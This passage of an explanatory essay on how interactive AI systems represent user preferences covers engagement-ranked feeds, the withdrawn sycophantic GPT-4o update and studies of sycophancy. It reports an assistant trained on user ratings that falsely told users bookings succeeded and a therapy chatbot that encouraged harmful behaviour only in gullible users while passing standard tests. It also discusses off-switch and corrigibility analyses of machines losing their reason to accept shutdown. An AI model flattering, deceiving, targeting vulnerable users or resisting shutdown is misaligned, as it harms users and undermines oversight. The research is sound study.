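| Coffees served at random | 1.12 |
| Mixtures that depend on a person's groups | 1.08 |

Compared with random serving, the single mixture raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups, including the worst-off. Using group membership fixed most of these losses, but the system had to know everyone's groups, which the researchers had picked partly by looking at the data. This approach doesn't guarantee the same improvement for a minority that nobody thought to list, and a designer may have good reasons not to collect people's age or gender for coffee recommendations.

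### When the system should want something else

So far the aim has been to represent users' preferences faithfully. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe two systems that deliberately depart from those preferences, a tutoring program that does so for a later benefit and a courteous car that takes other people into account. The obvious objection is that this is paternalism (overriding people's choices for their own good).

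The objection mostly misses the car. A car that slows down for a cyclist when its passenger is in a hurry is protecting the cyclist, and the passenger's wishes were never the only ones that counted. The harder problem is how much weight to give other people. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use a single number for this:

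$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

The parameter λ sets how much weight an agent gives to another agent's outcomes relative to its own. When λ is zero, the agent considers only its own outcomes, and when λ is 1, only the other's. Pairs of simulated agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents that gave enough weight to each other's outcomes kept cooperating, but agents that learned to predict their partner and gave no weight to its outcomes did not.

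Agents that showed concern for others were exploited when the others didn't return it. With the study's payoffs, an agent that considers only the current round will cooperate with a player who is sure to cooperate if λ is above 0.4, but with a player who is sure to defect if λ is above 0.2, because cooperating gives a defector so much. Similarly, a car with a high, fixed λ might keep giving way to drivers who had learned to push in front of it. It would need to respond to how others behave, while still braking for a pedestrian who steps out rudely.

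The tutor is easier to accuse of paternalism because it overrules the person it is meant to help. Dietrich and List mention that pooling can also reconcile one person's conflicting selves. The tutor does something like this, and whoever chooses how much weight each self gets decides how often the tutor overrules the student. Suppose a tired student gives 0.8 to stopping an exercise and 0.2 to finishing it, but would give 0.1 and 0.9 when thinking about next month's exam. Under geometric pooling, the tutor should continue the exercise if the second set of preferences gets more than 39% of the weight.

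Some evidence supports giving weight to later judgements. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on immediate feedback can teach an AI system to give misleading answers that please people now and serve them badly later. It shows evaluators a simulation of what would happen next before they judge the answer, and reports that this matches users' underlying interests better. This is less paternalistic than letting the designer decide what is good for people, because their own judgement remains the standard. But that judgement depends on the simulation being accurate. If a tutor wrongly predicts that a student will later be grateful, the prediction gives it no added justification for continuing.

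Murray-Smith and colleagues point out that relieving people of a task also reduces their freedom over it. They suggest that a system designed for freedom would let users choose how much autonomy to give it and leave them several ways to get what they want. The tutor, for example, could ask the student before term how hard to push, say when it is using that permission, and always let the student stop. A student who has agreed to this has little reason to complain if the tutor overrules them on a bad evening. The case for overruling the student is much weaker if the designer chose the goal as well as the weight, or if the student pays for the extra lessons.

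## When an interactive system acts on the wrong preferences

A tutor that overrules a student with the student's permission departs from the student's wishes on purpose. Other systems do so by mistake, because they encode the wrong preferences. Some errors are harmless. For example, the messaging assistant acts the same way if an error leaves its preference for a correct message on the same side of its switching point. Errors matter when they change what the system does, which can happen in several ways.

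### How the encoding goes wrong

Designers often replace what they care about with something they can measure. A video service can't observe whether an evening's viewing was worth it, so its designers might use session length as a proxy and give long sessions a high preference probability. If the proxy is bad, sessions get longer, which looks like success in the company's figures, but people say when asked that they are no better off.

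Sometimes a system's preference model leaves out an outcome that matters to the user. Suppose an email assistant models a user's preferences about tone and length but not privacy, and it keeps mentioning the user's illness to colleagues. The user rejects those drafts. The assistant can attribute the rejections only to tone or length, so it infers that the user wants shorter emails. The user sees the same problem return no matter how often they correct it, while settings that used to be fine start to drift.

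A system can also mistake a momentary wish for a lasting one. Someone who watches another video at one in the morning does want it at that moment. Two signs of this error are that people choose differently in advance than on the spot, and that they use a service heavily and then delete it.

A wrong assumption about a user's preferences is hardest to notice when the system changes those preferences to match it. Suppose a news app wrongly assumes that a reader likes outrage, and after a month of stories that provoke it, the reader does. The app's predictions would become accurate, the complaints would stop, and the prior would pass the usual validation tests. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the reader's preferences with those of similar people who didn't use the app, or with the reader's own preferences beforehand.

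### Feeds that rank by engagement

In 2023 Twitter ranked the tweets in each feed by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets this algorithm chose. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, and fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

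Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

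Engagement wasn't a useless proxy, since averaged over all tweets it did about as well as showing the newest ones. It failed on political tweets, presumably because anger draws replies even from people who would rather not have seen it. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter at a single point in time, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. There is good evidence that the feed showed people political tweets they didn't want, but much less evidence that this changed them for long.

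People sometimes engage with things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away.

In their model, a user has a planning self and an impulsive self. After each item, the planning self stays interested with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one whatever the planning self wants. An item is worth *v* on average while the planning self is interested and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. On average, then,

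$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value per visit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The planning self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the value would be negative. The table uses illustrative numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the planning self's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
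| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but visits in one are worth nine times as much as in the other. In the last row, the user quits. A platform that kept making its content harder to stop would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only *p*, maximising session length leaves the user with exactly zero value. This result doesn't depend on advertising revenue, because they assume the platform is trying to make its users happy.

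In this model, the planning self decides whether to come back, so that decision is more informative than the length of a visit. The model also counts only the planning self's preferences, so someone who meant to stop after one episode but kept watching and enjoyed the evening is treated as worse off. The Twitter results fit the model but don't test it, because participants said what they wanted to see, not whether they regretted the time they spent.

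### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people when it shouldn't have. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

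OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes had each looked helpful on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

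Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If training uses a weighted average of the two, the frank answer scores higher as long as the thumbs signal has less than a quarter of the weight. Above a quarter, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the sycophantic model from being released. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision. Thumbs-up ratings had also been a poor proxy in training.

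The case is strong evidence that a model like this can pass a developer's ordinary tests, including a trial on real users. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's answers more highly and were 13% more inclined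 to use it again.

Because the experiment compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, it can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their three-week trial, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or were in a group without one. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

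In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. But Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier asked another group what they wanted from an AI and from people close to them, and that group valued understanding and validation much more from people. A designer who relied on those answers would build a different assistant from a designer who relied on which AI people chose.

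An assistant can also lose approval by being accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested whether it stuck to correct answers when a user pushed back. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be very agreeable. But when about 400 people used these versions to discuss policy or improve an email, they found the accurate one the least respectful and the least satisfying. They didn't rate the agreeable versions above the one with no special instructions, so in these tasks people seem to have minded contradiction more than they enjoyed extra praise. The emails were about equally good with every version.

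*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against assuming that a sycophantic AI pushes people further apart. The study gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people apart. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less but still didn't push them apart, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

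The studies' different comparisons help reconcile these results. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a slanted adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared a slanted adviser with a critical one. Even a slanted adviser mentions things people hadn't thought of, so an assistant can leave people better informed than they would have been alone and still serve them worse than a franker assistant would. The subject probably matters too, since people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise.

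Some users notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many people discussing ChatGPT considered its flattery irritating rather than harmful. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction. People who discuss a product in public aren't representative of all users, and those who enjoy being flattered may have little reason to mention it.

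### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users, since it would be unethical to train an assistant to exploit vulnerable people and then release it to study the effects. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on the simulated users' positive and negative ratings.

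In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it.

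Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the best ratings from both groups. The targeting also made the problem hard to find, because the chatbot scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

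The safeguards worked only in part. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about success, but training still rewarded good ratings, and the assistant learned to get them by talking users out of the trip.

These ratings were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. They found similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. The withdrawn GPT-4o update also used a reward based on users' ratings, but OpenAI's accounts describe flattery of users in general, not a model that singled out the gullible. Training can produce that kind of targeting in simulation, but none of the field evidence above shows it happening in a product.

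### When the system can change what people want

In the cases so far, the system was wrong about preferences that did not change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses theoretically what happens when the system's actions can change those preferences. In its main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which he would hate now but would want more of once he believed them. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment, its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him.

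The same thing can happen with a preference prior. Suppose a reader gives balanced articles a probability of 0.9 and outraged ones 0.1, but one day of outraged articles would raise the second figure to 0.99. Balanced articles score ln 0.9, or −0.105 nats, every day. Outraged articles score −2.30 on the first day and −0.01 on each day after that. An app that maximizes the total score over 24 days shows balanced articles, while one that maximizes it over 25 days shows outraged articles and changes the reader's preferences.

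The app gains from the change only because the reader's new taste is more concentrated. If the converted reader gave outrage a preference of 0.9, the app would never recover the loss from the first day. Pragmatic value is highest when a person puts nearly all their preference on one outcome and gets it, so a system that can shape tastes can increase pragmatic value by narrowing them. A designer who turns rewards into a preference prior can ignore the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one only while the preferences are fixed, because the constant affects the decision once the system can change them.

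Planning less far ahead would protect this reader, but it wouldn't help in every case. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention today but loses trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, and planning further ahead prevents this.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count and find flaws in all of them. Scoring everything by a person's original preferences stops the system from drawing someone into conspiracy theories, but it would also keep an existing believer in them permanently. Scoring by the person's final preferences permits any change the system makes to the person, because the changed person will approve. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings is close to this second rule, since raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

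The most cautious rule allows a course of action only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. For Bob, that allows only doing nothing. Less cautious rules need someone to decide which influences are legitimate, and they can't do so from the numbers, because the figures for the news reader could equally describe someone who dislikes jazz until a friend takes them to a concert.

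### Using considered judgements

One remedy for a bad proxy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues did this, then re-sorted the 20 or so tweets shown to each person by whether that person had said they wanted such tweets. The top ten were less angry and partisan than Twitter's selection, and they made readers happier.

But the new feed was less hostile towards the reader's own side and about as hostile towards the other side as before. It also had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, though the researchers had supplied that preference for civility. Both feeds were re-rankings of a small set of tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, and nobody used either feed.

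Waiting longer before asking users to judge an assistant may not help much. Participants in the three-week trial rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful throughout. They could not learn what a franker answer would have led to. To make a useful judgement, people need information as well as time, such as whether a quarrel ended after they followed the advice.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let testers' doubts block a release even when the user figures look good. The second change seems more promising, because in April 2025 it was the testers' doubts that proved correct.

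### Letting people correct the system

OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. This should help people who find flattery irritating, but it will do less for those who enjoy flattery, since more than half of the people who tried three styles picked the sycophantic one. Settings also can't correct an outcome the designer left out. The user whose assistant kept mentioning their illness needed a way to tell it about the problem in their own words, and the assistant needed a way to represent what they said.

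Corrections can conflict as well. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, her first one was pointless, but if it always follows the first, she can't change her mind. One reasonable compromise is to let her choose a delay when she sets the rule, so that cancelling it takes a day. She could then still change the rule, but not in the moment of temptation she was guarding against.

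### Staying uncertain and asking

A system that is uncertain about people's preferences has a reason to let them correct it. This argument is usually set in an assistance game, where a person and a machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is and the machine has to infer it from what the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

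Suppose the messaging assistant is considering a message that it thinks is probably welcome. It gives an 80% chance that sending is worth 1 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −3, where not sending is worth 0. Sending at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If the assistant shows the message first and the user blocks it when it is unwelcome, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. In general, with *U* as the value of the action,

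$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to the person, and the right side is the value of the best the machine can do alone. The two are equal when the machine is certain whether the action is good or bad, so its incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty.

The inequality assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that asking has no drawbacks. If the user sometimes wrongly blocks or approves messages, asking becomes less useful, and above an error rate of about 43% the assistant does better to send without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit, which means that a machine has less reason to defer when it estimates that its user's judgement is poor.

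Ryan Carey raised a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018): the argument works only if the machine's prior over what the person wants includes the truth. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the standard form of assistance game.) Carey constructed cases in which an error in the machine's set of possible rewards removed its reason to obey a shutdown command.

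Suppose a messaging assistant's user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the assistant starts with a 20% prior chance that its messages are unwelcome, one refusal raises the chance to 69%, and it stops sending them. With a prior of 0.1%, it takes three refusals. With a prior of zero, the assistant never stops, because it treats every refusal as a mistake. It also has no reason to ask the user, since it predicts that asking could only lead it to act on a wrong answer.

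One response is to use a broader prior that gives every possible preference some probability. This works for preferences the model can describe, but it doesn't help when the model has no variable for what the person cares about, as with the email assistant and privacy. Ma and colleagues' system for open-ended conversation addresses this by adding goals to its list as people mention them. This makes exact inference impractical, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the system will find the right goals.

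Another reply is that the machine can detect when none of its explanations fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that estimates how well the preferences it can represent explain a person's correction. When none explains it well, the robot learns little from it. This avoids false conclusions like the one about shorter emails, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person meant. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and others, suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience, partly because their models of people may be wrong.

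Carey suggested looking for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on less than the whole prior, such as one small, carefully checked component. This is fairly easy for everyday software, since people can close an app whatever it has inferred about them, but the app can still misread every refusal until they do.

None of these replies helps when the person sees nothing to correct. The argument for deferring assumes that people will object to actions that are bad for them, but the users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it.
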